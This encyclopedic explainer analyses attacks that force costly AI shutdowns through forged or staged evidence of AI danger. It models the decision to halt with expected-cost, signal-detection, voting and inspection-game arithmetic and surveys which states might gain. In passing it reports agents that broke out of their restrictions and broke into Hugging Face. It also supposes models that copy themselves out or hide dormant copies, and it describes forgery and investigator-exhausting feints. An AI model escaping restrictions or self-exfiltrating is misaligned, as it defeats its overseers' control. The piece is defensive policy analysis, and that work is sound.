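# Staged AI incidents and false alarms used to force costly AI shutdowns

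## What it means to attack a society by triggering its AI shutdown

An induced shutdown is an attack on people who depend on artificial intelligence (AI). The attacker supplies misleading evidence that an AI system has become dangerous, and a government or the company running the system switches it off in good faith. The attacker doesn't break into the shutdown mechanism. The people using the system at the time bear the losses.

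As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a hostile state using a staged incident or false alarm to force a large AI shutdown. There is direct evidence that governments and companies have halted AI systems, and some have described the rules they use to decide when to do so. The possibility that someone could trigger a shutdown with faked evidence is an inference from how those decisions are made.

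Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, had already warned that as AI becomes integral to running society, it may create weaknesses that bad actors can exploit. In one of their examples, researchers imperceptibly altered an image of a stop sign, and an AI model read it as a yield sign. An induced shutdown instead relies on a mistake by the people supervising the AI, which may itself be working perfectly.

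Several kinds of attacker might try to trigger a shutdown. A hostile state could want to slow a rival's economy, research or defences without open conflict. A saboteur, perhaps an insider with a grievance, wants the disruption itself or private gain from it. An interest group wants the technology stopped or a competitor's product off the market, and may see a faked emergency as a quick way to get a halt it already thinks is justified.

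### What a halt is, and who can order one

A halt is an emergency stop, suspension or severe slowing of AI systems, whether a government orders it or the operator acts on its own initiative. The press and draft laws mostly use the term "kill switch", which suggests a single button. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the idea to the dedicated safety systems that stop a refinery or chemical plant under hazardous conditions. It describes many possible switches for AI, at levels from the hardware up to the software and communications through which a system acts. At each level, an operator can intervene narrowly or bluntly.

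The smallest shutdowns affect only one customer's account or part of it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) or a company's entire account. A developer can also withdraw a whole model while keeping its other models running. In a data centre, operators can disconnect anything from one chip to the whole building. On a network, they can block one address or cut the connections between many. Some broader measures would disrupt far more than AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest research into last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid, against a system that has spread to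 personal computers. They leave open whether anything could stop such a system.

*What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable, and a global one almost impossible. Even a convincing forged incident could not stop all AI everywhere, because nobody has the means to do that. It could, however, lead people to stop one widely used model, because the means to do so exist and have been used before.

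The halting authority is the person, company or agency that decides whether to halt. It may be different from the party that can carry out the halt, which Feldgoise and colleagues call the "intervention owner". For instance, a cloud company may control the servers on which another firm's model runs. Often one company fills both roles. OpenAI describes a small halt of this kind: staff noticed unwanted behaviour in a model during limited internal use, paused access to it, strengthened its safeguards and then restored access.

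Governments can also order halts, and the US government has done so using laws written for other purposes. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the two main powers. Through sanctions, the Treasury can forbid American firms from doing business with a named party. Through export controls, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of technology to a destination, a use or a category of user. On June 12, 2026, Commerce used export controls to order the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to restrict access to US citizens only, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for everyone.

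The US government may gain an explicit power to shut down AI systems. After OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu's office publicised on July 23. In September, however, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

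### Why a halt is costly

The June order is the clearest evidence so far of the harm a shutdown can do. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the two models were offline worldwide for 18 days. The US government had acted to keep the models from being used for cyberattacks, but the shutdown hurt the people defending against such attacks, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, which must have reduced the harm. A halt to all of a company's models, or to all models above some level of ability, would remove those substitutes too. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

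Halting research also costs money, even when customers notice nothing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused one form of training for its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

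An example from banking shows how little it can take to ruin a dependent party. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. Chavez recounts that the Treasury never finalised the measure, but the day after the proposal MBaer dropped its appeal against the loss of its Swiss licence and went into liquidation. The bank was already in serious trouble, so the proposal was not the only cause.

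These costs also hinder an attacker, because they make authorities reluctant to order a shutdown. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build.

### Triggers, false alarms and missed emergencies

A trigger is the event or evidence that a rule, a procedure or an official treats as grounds for a halt. For a long time there were hardly any agreed triggers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI escaping human oversight should set off an emergency response. Without a threshold, an attacker has to guess what will alarm officials, and officials have no standard for judging whether the alarm justifies a halt.

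OpenAI has since published a rule for pausing activity in its own research. Automated monitors watch a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is wrong. The rule is hard for an outsider to exploit, since the alerts come from data inside the company and the pause covers only the activity in question. But it means that an alert can halt work even if no one is convinced of the danger, as long as the teams can't rule it out in time. Axios reports that OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

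Any such rule can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the rule is triggered without a real emergency, whether by mistake or deliberately. A missed emergency occurs when there is a real emergency but the halt comes too late or not at all. The July break-in had elements of a missed emergency. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team saw agents getting around their restrictions in late May, but the leaders handling a security incident on July 5 did not understand what this meant.

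The verification delay is the time a halting authority spends checking a trigger before it acts. OpenAI's rule caps this delay at half an hour. An authority can act early without committing to a long stoppage by using a provisional halt, which is a limited stop on weak evidence that ends automatically unless better evidence arrives.

In computer security, a denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to its rightful users. The familiar version floods a server with more traffic than it can handle. An attacker who induces an AI shutdown gets the same result by triggering the safety procedure, without sending the server any hostile traffic.

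### The attack as a chain

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous account posts what appear to be internal logs from a large AI company, showing that one of its models has copied itself to outside servers. The model has done nothing of the kind. Reporters and a minister's office call the company, and by evening officials are discussing whether to suspend the model.

Forged logs can cause a halt only if they look authentic to people who know the real ones, someone notices them among the many rumours about AI that circulate in any week, and they reach an authority that can order a halt through a channel it takes seriously. Somani and colleagues recommend mandatory incident reporting and protected channels for whistleblowers. Both would bring genuine warnings to officials sooner, but they would also bring a good forgery sooner unless whoever receives the report can check where it came from.

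The attack should fail most often at the assessment. A model that copied itself would have had to send a lot of data somewhere, so the network operator's traffic records ought to show the transfer. Unlike more logs from the same leak, these records are an independent channel, meaning a source of evidence that an attacker cannot forge by forging the others. But time is a difficulty. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley pointed out to Hall that people would have to decide on a halt, potentially before they have all the information.

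The confidence needed to order a halt depends on the size of the halt. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the response to a real loss of control into detection, verification, containment, neutralising the threat, and recovery. He wants extremely high confidence and the highest political authorisation before anyone shuts down power or other critical infrastructure, partly because a false positive would do so much harm. For fast accidents among interacting AI systems, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers, like those that stop trading when share prices plunge. He also argues that the response should work even where detection and verification work poorly. That is sensible in a real emergency, but it also lets a faked incident trigger a halt. The risk is greatest for medium-sized halts, which are large enough to do harm but still quick to order.

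Once people believe the incident is real, someone has to order an intervention. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the issuer may need to know: where the incident originates, the least disruptive intervention that would stop it, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A forged incident has no true origin, so looking for one may expose the hoax. But officials who cannot find the escaped model may instead conclude that it could be anywhere and order something broader. The mechanism's owner can still object or go to court, though in June Anthropic complied at once and, according to HSF Kramer, chose to work with the government instead of suing.

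The last step is restoring service, and much of the damage depends on how long that takes. Gruetzemacher would let circuit-breakers reset quickly, with systems restarting in a diagnostic "safe mode". If the suspected cause is an AI working against its overseers, he would keep each measure in place until checks confirm that the threat is gone, since such a system might have hidden dormant copies of itself on consumer devices. An honest company cannot easily prove that no hidden copy exists, so a forger who alleges self-copying, as in the invented leak, has chosen the accusation that takes longest to clear. Even in June, with no escaped model to look for, the government restored access in stages. It let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

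### Four things that are easy to confuse

The forged logs are a fabricated sign, meaning false evidence made to convince others that an AI system is dangerous or out of control. The event they describe never happened, so a search for the event itself should find nothing.

A staged incident involves a real event. Suppose the attackers had obtained the model, run it on outside servers and left traces suggesting that the model was responsible. Investigators would find an actual copy of the model and have to establish who put it there, which takes longer than spotting a fake document. The distinction between staged and genuine incidents is less clear when people provoke an AI into misbehaving, because the behaviour is then partly the system's own.

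A third possibility is that somebody presents a genuine but minor fault as a catastrophe, in which case every document may be authentic. Anthropic believes something similar lay behind the June order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics, and the company understood the concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, however, and Chavez reports that officials feared serious cybersecurity risks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Nothing public suggests that anyone exaggerated the flaw to force a shutdown.

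Breaking into the shutdown mechanism is a different attack and falls outside the subject. An intruder might steal an operator's credentials and press the button. If chips came to depend on a regular "keep-alive" message from the authorities, as Nitzberg suggested to Hall, an intruder might block the message. Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised circuit-breaker should default to disconnection, in which case tampering with it would also cause a halt. The remedy for all these attacks is better security around the switch, but that would not prevent an induced shutdown, because the person operating the switch is authorized to do so.

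## Theory: how a deliberate faker changes the decision to halt

An authority deciding whether to halt an AI system has to act on evidence that may be wrong. Statisticians, safety engineers and game theorists have long studied that problem for radar operators, chemical plants and weapons inspectors. Their models were built for other dangers, so they apply to induced shutdowns only by analogy. The dollar amounts and yearly rates in the worked example are illustrations, not estimates.

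### When a halt is worth its cost

Let H be the cost of a halt and L the loss from a real emergency if nobody stops it. Assume that a halt averts the whole of L. An authority that halts pays H whether or not the emergency is real. An authority that does nothing loses L if the emergency is real and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability that the emergency is real. Halting is the cheaper choice when p × L exceeds H, or

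p > H/L.

If a halt costs $20 billion and an emergency costs $300 billion, the threshold for halting is a 6.7% chance that the emergency is real. An authority that halts at exactly that threshold will be responding to a false alarm 14 times out of 15, but halting will still be the right decision each time.

Earthquake warnings follow the same logic. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, considered a user for whom damage costs 100 times as much as taking cover. If this user acts only when damaging shaking is more likely than not, the warnings save 28% of the losses. Acting at a probability of 5% saves 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are false. They doubt that such warnings suit nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. AI halts cover a similar range, from pausing one agent,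 which is closer to ducking under a desk, to withdrawing a model that a whole economy uses, which is closer to shutting down a reactor.

The rule assumes that the halt works. If it averts only half the loss, perhaps because a model has already copied itself elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 13.3%. The rule also assumes that a halt costs the same in a real emergency as in a false one. In a real emergency the system might have to go offline eventually anyway, but allowing for this lowers the threshold only slightly, to H/(H + L), or 6.25%.

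Who bears the costs matters more. An official who expects blame for a catastrophe but bears only a quarter of the economic damage from a halt will act at a 1.7% probability of catastrophe instead of 6.7%, so an attacker benefits from targeting such an official. A forger can also lower the threshold by alleging a worse disaster, and it falls to 0.67% if the forged evidence points to $3 trillion in damage. The authority can resist this only by giving less credence to more extreme claims, which is hard under pressure.

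The rule also assumes that p doesn't depend on the alert threshold. That is reasonable for earthquakes, but a forger may well respond to the threshold.

### Fakes make true signs harder to believe

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how many alarms occur without an emergency. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of a computer network where 1% of traffic is hostile and a detector classifies 90% of all traffic correctly. About 92% of the detector's alarms are false, because harmless traffic is so much more common. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that such a detector is limited more by its false-alarm rate than by the share of attacks it catches.

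Suppose that convincing signs of an AI emergency reach the halting authority from three sources. Real emergencies produce 0.018 signs a year, or about one every 55 years, innocent errors produce 0.1, and deliberate fakes produce 0.3. The authority cannot tell them apart at first sight. Without the fakes, the share of signs that are real is 0.018/0.118, or 15.3%, which is well above the 6.7% threshold, so the authority should halt every time. Adding the fakes lowers the share to 0.018/0.418, or 4.3%, which is below the threshold, so the authority should not halt at all.

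| Signs reaching the authority | Number per year | Share that are real | Best response | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real signs and errors | 0.118 | 15.3% | Halt | $2.4 billion |
| Real signs, errors and fakes | 0.418 | 4.3% | Do not halt | $5.4 billion |
| The same, after checks | 0.068 | 26.5% | Halt | $1.4 billion |

An attacker who simply wants to do harm succeeds however the authority responds, but one who wants the AI switched off succeeds only if the authority keeps halting. If the authority keeps halting at every sign, the yearly cost rises to $8.4 billion, of which the fakes account for $6 billion. If it stops believing the signs, fakes no longer cause halts, but neither does the next real emergency. The expected cost is then $5.4 billion a year, more than twice what it was before the fakes began.

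The authority should stop halting once fakes exceed only 0.152 a year, or about one every six and a half years. Any alarm has a similar break-even point. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated one for robots and found that even an ideal detector breaks even only if its false-alarm rate is no higher than 2.0–3.3%.

Nobody knows the rates used in this calculation, and with one real sign in 55 years, no official will see enough cases to measure them. An authority should halt at every sign if it guesses 0.1 fakes a year, but at none if it guesses 0.2. The calculation can therefore show which way fakes push the decision, but not whether to halt in a particular case.

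An attacker can therefore do damage just by changing that guess. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) similarly argues that the victim of a cyberattack decides whom to blame based partly on the technical evidence and partly on how it expects each rival to behave. A fake that investigators publicly expose causes no halt, but it gives officials a reason to doubt the next sign. A company with a real emergency could exploit the same doubt.

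Expectations also affect whom a forger would choose to frame. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, attackers prefer to imitate rivals who are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Their examples include the Russian military hackers who, according to American authorities, used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. By the same reasoning, an AI system with a record of breaking out of its restrictions is a better target to frame than one with a clean record. OpenAI's agents have had such a record since July.

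### Why a stricter standard is not enough

Operators can respond to faked incidents by requiring more alarming evidence before they halt. In signal detection theory, this is raising the detection threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more real events. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of real events detected against the false alarm rate at each threshold. Raising the threshold is worthwhile when false signs tend to look weaker than real ones.

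Innocent errors usually look weaker than real signs, but a forger can read the standard and meet it. Suppose a stricter standard excludes 80% of errors and 30% of real signs, but only 10% of fakes. Without fakes, this would raise the share of signs that are real from 15.3% to 38.7%. With fakes, the share falls slightly, from 4.3% to 4.2%, so the authority loses 30% of the real signs without making the signs that pass more reliable.

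Checks help more when they test something hard to forge, such as a cryptographic signature on a log. If they reject 90% of the fakes and 80% of the errors, 0.03 fakes and 0.02 errors remain each year, alongside the 0.018 real signs. The share of signs that are real rises to 26.5%, so the authority can halt again. The yearly cost is lower than it was before the attacker appeared, because the checks also remove most of the errors.

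That result assumes that the checks never reject a real sign. If they wrongly rejected one in ten, the share would still be 24.5%, but the missed emergencies would raise the yearly cost from $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. An authority therefore has to count both kinds of mistake. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that those who monitor AI systems set and document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate. That would at least require a halting authority to state openly how it weighs H against L.

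### How long to keep checking

So far the checks have taken no time, but in a real emergency the damage may grow while the authority investigates. Suppose it grows by G each hour until it reaches the full $300 billion. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) makes a similar assumption about arms-control inspections, where the inspector's loss increases in proportion to the time a violation goes undetected.

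Suppose also that every four hours of checking exposes half of the false signs still standing and rejects no real ones. Twelve hours would then expose 87.5% of them, the same overall proportion as the checks in the example. If the authority checks for t hours and then halts unless it has exposed the sign as false, its expected cost per sign is

p(H + Gt) + (1 − p) × H × 2^(−t/4).

Here p is the probability before checking, 4.3%. The first part is the cost if the emergency is real, which grows with the delay. The second is the cost of a needless halt, which shrinks as the checks expose more false signs. The authority should continue as long as another hour saves more in needless halts than it adds in expected damage. The best delay is

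t = (1/k) × ln[(1 − p)Hk / (pG)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is the rate at which checking exposes false signs, 0.173 per hour in this case.

For a slow emergency, in which damage grows by $1 billion an hour, the best delay is about 25 hours. By then a sign that has survived the checks is 78% likely to be real, and the expected cost of the whole policy is $2.2 billion per sign. For a fast emergency, in which damage grows by $20 billion an hour, the best delay is just under 8 hours, and the authority has to halt when it is about 15% confident that the sign is real.

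In the fast case, checking is only slightly cheaper than ignoring the sign. Its expected cost is $12.5 billion per sign, compared with $12.9 billion for ignoring the sign and $20 billion for halting at once. If the damage grows by more than about $21 billion an hour, ignoring the sign is the cheapest of the three. These are the emergencies in which a quick halt would do the most good, but the fakes have made an immediate halt too expensive, and the checks take too long.

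The authority could reduce its expected cost by checking faster or by ordering a provisional halt. If checks exposed half of the false signs in one hour instead of four, the best delay in the fast case would be about 4 hours and the expected cost would be $5.5 billion. If a provisional halt cost $0.2 billion an hour and prevented nine-tenths of the growing damage during the checks, the authority could check for about 20 hours, and its expected cost would fall to $4.4 billion. An average fake would then cost society about $1.7 billion, compared with $5.2 billion under the 8-hour policy. The attacker would still gain something, since every fake would cause at least a short interruption.

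OpenAI's half-hour rule makes sense because pausing one internal activity does little harm. If the same rule applied to a model with millions of users, an attacker would be able to halt the model with little effort.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions that together justify raising an AI incident to the international level before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. In the terms used here, the first condition means that damage grows quickly and the second that p × L is large. The third is a problem when someone may be faking, because if no one can see the whole path, no one can easily refute a false account of it. It is a good reason to alert others and seek more evidence, but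 a weaker reason to order a large halt.

An attacker can also lengthen the delay on purpose. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an adversary who exhausts the attention of security staff with large numbers of feints so that they overlook the real attack. The feints don't have to be convincing enough to cause a halt. If three arrived with a real sign and one team of investigators split its time equally among all four, the time needed to expose half of the false signs would rise from 4 hours to 16, and the fast emergency would be over by then. The tactic is feasible against automated detectors. *RADAMS* (2021) describes tools that produce false alarms by matching the patterns a detector looks for, which researchers tested successfully on the intrusion detector Snort.

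### Voting among alarms

Safety engineers face the same two errors when they design emergency stops for industrial plants. They call a missed emergency a failure on demand and a needless stop a spurious trip (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*). The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate, but Ye (2020) reports in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that designers are often unfamiliar with the concept and preoccupied with failures on demand. People who plan for AI emergencies could easily neglect needless shutdowns too, because a missed catastrophe is easier to picture.

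Plants often use several sensors with a voting rule that determines when to shut down. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that in a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can shut the plant down alone. This protects well against a sensor that fails to trip but makes spurious trips more likely. Requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect. A two-out-of-three rule is a compromise that tolerates one sensor wrongly tripping or wrongly staying silent.

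The effect is easy to calculate if the channels err independently. If each of n channels gives a false alarm with probability a, the probability that at least k of them do is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n−i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i channels out of n. For two out of three this comes to 3a²(1 − a) + a³. A two-out-of-three rule misses an emergency when at least two channels miss it, so the same formula gives the miss rate, with each channel's probability of a miss in place of a.

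Suppose there are three independent channels for detecting an emergency, such as a company's own logs, a network operator's traffic records and a cloud provider's records of computing use. Each has a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong and a 5% chance of missing a real emergency.

| Alarms required | False alarm, no attacker | False alarm, one channel forged | False alarm, one forgery feeding all three | Missed emergency |
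|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3% | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2% | 100% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% | 14% |

Halting on any single alarm misses the fewest real emergencies, but an attacker needs to forge only the weakest channel. Under the two-out-of-three rule, an attacker who controls one channel also needs an accidental false alarm from one of the other two, which happens about 2% of the time. Requiring all three alarms protects even better against forgery, but it misses one real emergency in seven, and anyone who can silence a single channel can prevent a halt.

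None of these rules helps if one forgery feeds all three channels. A newspaper, a minister's office and a security agency amount to one channel if they all rely on the same leaked log. Engineers call the equivalent problem in a plant a common cause failure, and SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2009) includes a model for it. Even if only one forgery in ten reaches all three channels and the rest reach only one, the attacker's chance of success under the two-out-of-three rule is about 12%. Most of that chance comes from the shared source, so a halting authority gains more by tracing where each alarm came from than by adding a fourth channel.

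Officials can vote too. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, applies the binomial formula to an alliance of four states that must decide together whether to retaliate for an attack. Across 14 sets of assumed error rates, giving every member an equal vote separated real attacks from false alarms best on average, and leaving the decision to one member did worst. With equal votes, the best threshold was usually two out of four. Excluding one set in which the members were almost guessing, the alliance then retaliated in 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms.

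That gives some support for requiring more than one office to approve a large halt. But Aambø assumes that the members judge independently and calls this highly unlikely in practice, since allies share intelligence and influence one another. A forger would be counting on the members not to judge independently.

### A game between the forger and the authority

The example has so far assumed 0.3 fakes a year whatever the authority does. But a forger who can choose how many fakes to produce will produce more when they trigger halts. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, model situations like this, in which each side adjusts to the other.

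Avenhaus illustrates it with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and there are no fines to collect, but if they check hardly anyone, many people travel free, so neither extreme is stable. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, inspectors check a proportion of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. At that rate, dodging the fare costs a passenger as much on average as paying it.

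Suppose an attacker values a halt at $5 billion, and each fake costs $1 billion, including preparation and the risk of punishment. If the authority halts at a convincing sign with probability h, the attacker gains an average of 5h − 1 billion dollars per fake, so faking is profitable when h is above 20%. The authority should halt only when there are fewer than 0.152 fakes a year. If it always halts, fakes multiply until it stops believing the signs, but if it never halts, the fakes stop and the signs become credible again.

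In equilibrium, the authority halts in response to one sign in five and the attacker produces 0.152 fakes a year. Fakes then cause a needless halt only about once in 33 years. Most of the damage comes from the four in five real emergencies that the authority ignores. The expected cost is $5.4 billion a year, the same as if the authority ignored every sign.

At this balance, doubling the attacker's costs, for example through harsher punishment, leaves the number of fakes unchanged, because the authority then halts at 40% of signs instead of 20%, which offsets the higher costs. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call the corresponding result for crime the central paradox, since the crime rate depends on the inspectors' costs and rewards and not on the size of the penalty. But in their simulations, where limited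 numbers of citizens and inspectors copy whoever is doing better, heavy penalties do suppress crime. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from the crime also suppress it, while moderate penalties are the least effective.

Neither version describes AI halts closely. There may be only a handful of capable forgers, without a large group of peers to copy, and attempts may be too rare for either side to learn the other's habits. An authority that halts readily gives forgers more reason to try, and the direction of this effect is more reliable than the numbers.

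The authority can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, the inspector announces a level of testing strict enough that the inspected state gains nothing by cheating, and the state then complies. In the example, an authority that credibly announced it would halt in response to slightly fewer than 20% of convincing signs would deter the fakes and reduce its expected cost to about $4.8 billion a year. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender benefits from committing in advance, and that the best policy may be to respond less forcefully to ambiguous evidence.

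A government would probably not decide at random whether to ignore a credible warning of catastrophe. Aambø leaves randomised rules out of the alliance model because they are very unlikely to be viable for a decision to retaliate. Randomness is easier to defend in lower-level decisions, such as when a detector should raise an alarm. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) models a defender who regularly changes a detector's alarm threshold at random, to balance the harm from false alarms against the damage from attacks that stay below the threshold. A halting authority could similarly randomise which checks it runs, so that a forger cannot prepare for all of them.

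Checks are worth more in the game than in the simple calculation because they can deter fakes. If they reject 90% of fakes, an attempt has at most a 10% chance of causing a halt. It costs the attacker $1 billion and returns at most $0.5 billion on average, so faking loses money even if the authority halts at every sign that passes the checks. With no fakes and 80% fewer errors, the expected cost falls to about $0.8 billion a year.

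This kind of deterrence has limits. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) analyzes a game between a network owner who disguises decoy computers as real ones and an opponent whose detector catches 90% of deceptions but also raises many false alarms. Under some conditions, the owner's best strategy is still to make every decoy look real. A check that catches 90% of fakes would likewise fail to deter a forger who gains more than ten times as much from a halt as they lose by making an attempt.

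## Theory: who would gain from forcing a shutdown, and who would not

Whether a check deters forgers depends on how much they stand to gain, which varies widely. No state, company or campaign group is publicly known to have tried to force a large AI shutdown with faked evidence, so this section infers their motives from strategists' writing about related attacks and from a few events outside AI.

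### What a hostile state could gain

The more a country relies on AI, the more a shutdown hurts it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that over half of US government agencies are adopting AI agents, and that agents already manage complex tasks in emergency response, transport, telecommunications, banking and healthcare. That reliance makes the data centres that run them attractive targets for espionage, sabotage and military attack. A hostile state could interrupt many of the same services without attacking a data centre if it persuaded the operator or the government to switch the models off.

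The main attraction of staging a false alarm is that the blame falls elsewhere. Investigators look for an intruder after a cyberattack, but after a successful false alarm they investigate an AI system that one of their own officials ordered stopped. Even if they discover the forgery, they still have to find the forger and show that a foreign government was behind it. A government would also find it awkward to retaliate for a shutdown it ordered itself.

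Forged documents are cheap compared with weapons, though a staged incident costs more than a forgery because something real has to happen. Some states already employ people for similar work. OpenAI has reported covert operations on Beijing's behalf to manipulate the American debate about AI, according to FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026).

A halt can also stop more copies of a model than physical sabotage can. Destroying one data centre leaves copies of the same model running in others, whereas one government order in June took two models offline worldwide.

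A false alarm is deniable, which makes it more useful to a state that wants to do damage and stay at peace than to one that is already fighting. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026. Iran was openly at war with the United States at the time, so deniability mattered less to it.

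### Whether a false alarm could replace sabotage

The best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI comes from Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. In 2025 they argued that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect countries to respond with cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure needed to train the most advanced models.

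Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival with a superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and endanger everyone else if it lost control. Either way, other states have a reason to act before the project succeeds. They also think that sabotage is relatively easy, so any state that tries to dominate should expect the others to wreck its project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls it a "hyperactive" form of that doctrine, because pre-emptive action is a constant danger.

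A false alarm could delay a rival's project, but it would be a poor deterrent. To be deterred, the rival has to know that someone sabotaged its project and would do so again, but a false alarm works only as long as the rival doesn't know about the sabotage.

A false alarm could also stop the wrong activity. The June order concerned access to two finished models, while a state that fears superintelligence wants to stop the training of the next one. An alarm about a public model might leave that training untouched, or even free some chips for it. To stop the training, the forger would need convincing evidence about a project that few outsiders can see.

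A state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI should want the rival's emergency stop to work. If it faked an incident and was exposed, officials would be more likely to doubt genuine warnings, which would weaken a protection the attacker also relies on. A state that mainly fears being dominated has less reason to hold back.

Some American analysts have discussed sabotage in more detail. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official. Its executive summary recommends an exercise to work out at what point and how Washington could step in to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match people on a wide variety of tasks. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if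 China gets it first. The summary does not mention military strikes, though several news outlets presented the report as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". But according to the French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes also describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. This is far from an endorsement. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, omits this warning and classes the proposal as a hazard.

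Stokes does not propose a false alarm in any of these accounts, but Wilkins quotes a relevant remark that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If that is right, deniability is less valuable than it seems. A state that can break into a rival's data centre without much risk has little reason to choose a forgery that works only if an official believes it.

### Catalytic war

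Cold War strategists worried about a similar deception, which they called catalytic war. A third party would provoke two powers into fighting each other, for example by exploding a nuclear weapon in one country so that it would blame the other. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed the danger in 1960. The third party might be a weaker state that hoped to see both powers ruined, or an ally that wanted to drag its protector into a war.

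No such war ever happened, and there were good reasons to think it unlikely. Radar and satellites could help show where a missile came from. A single explosion would not look like the massive first strike that each side expected from the other. Once both sides had weapons that could survive an attack, neither had to respond before it knew more.

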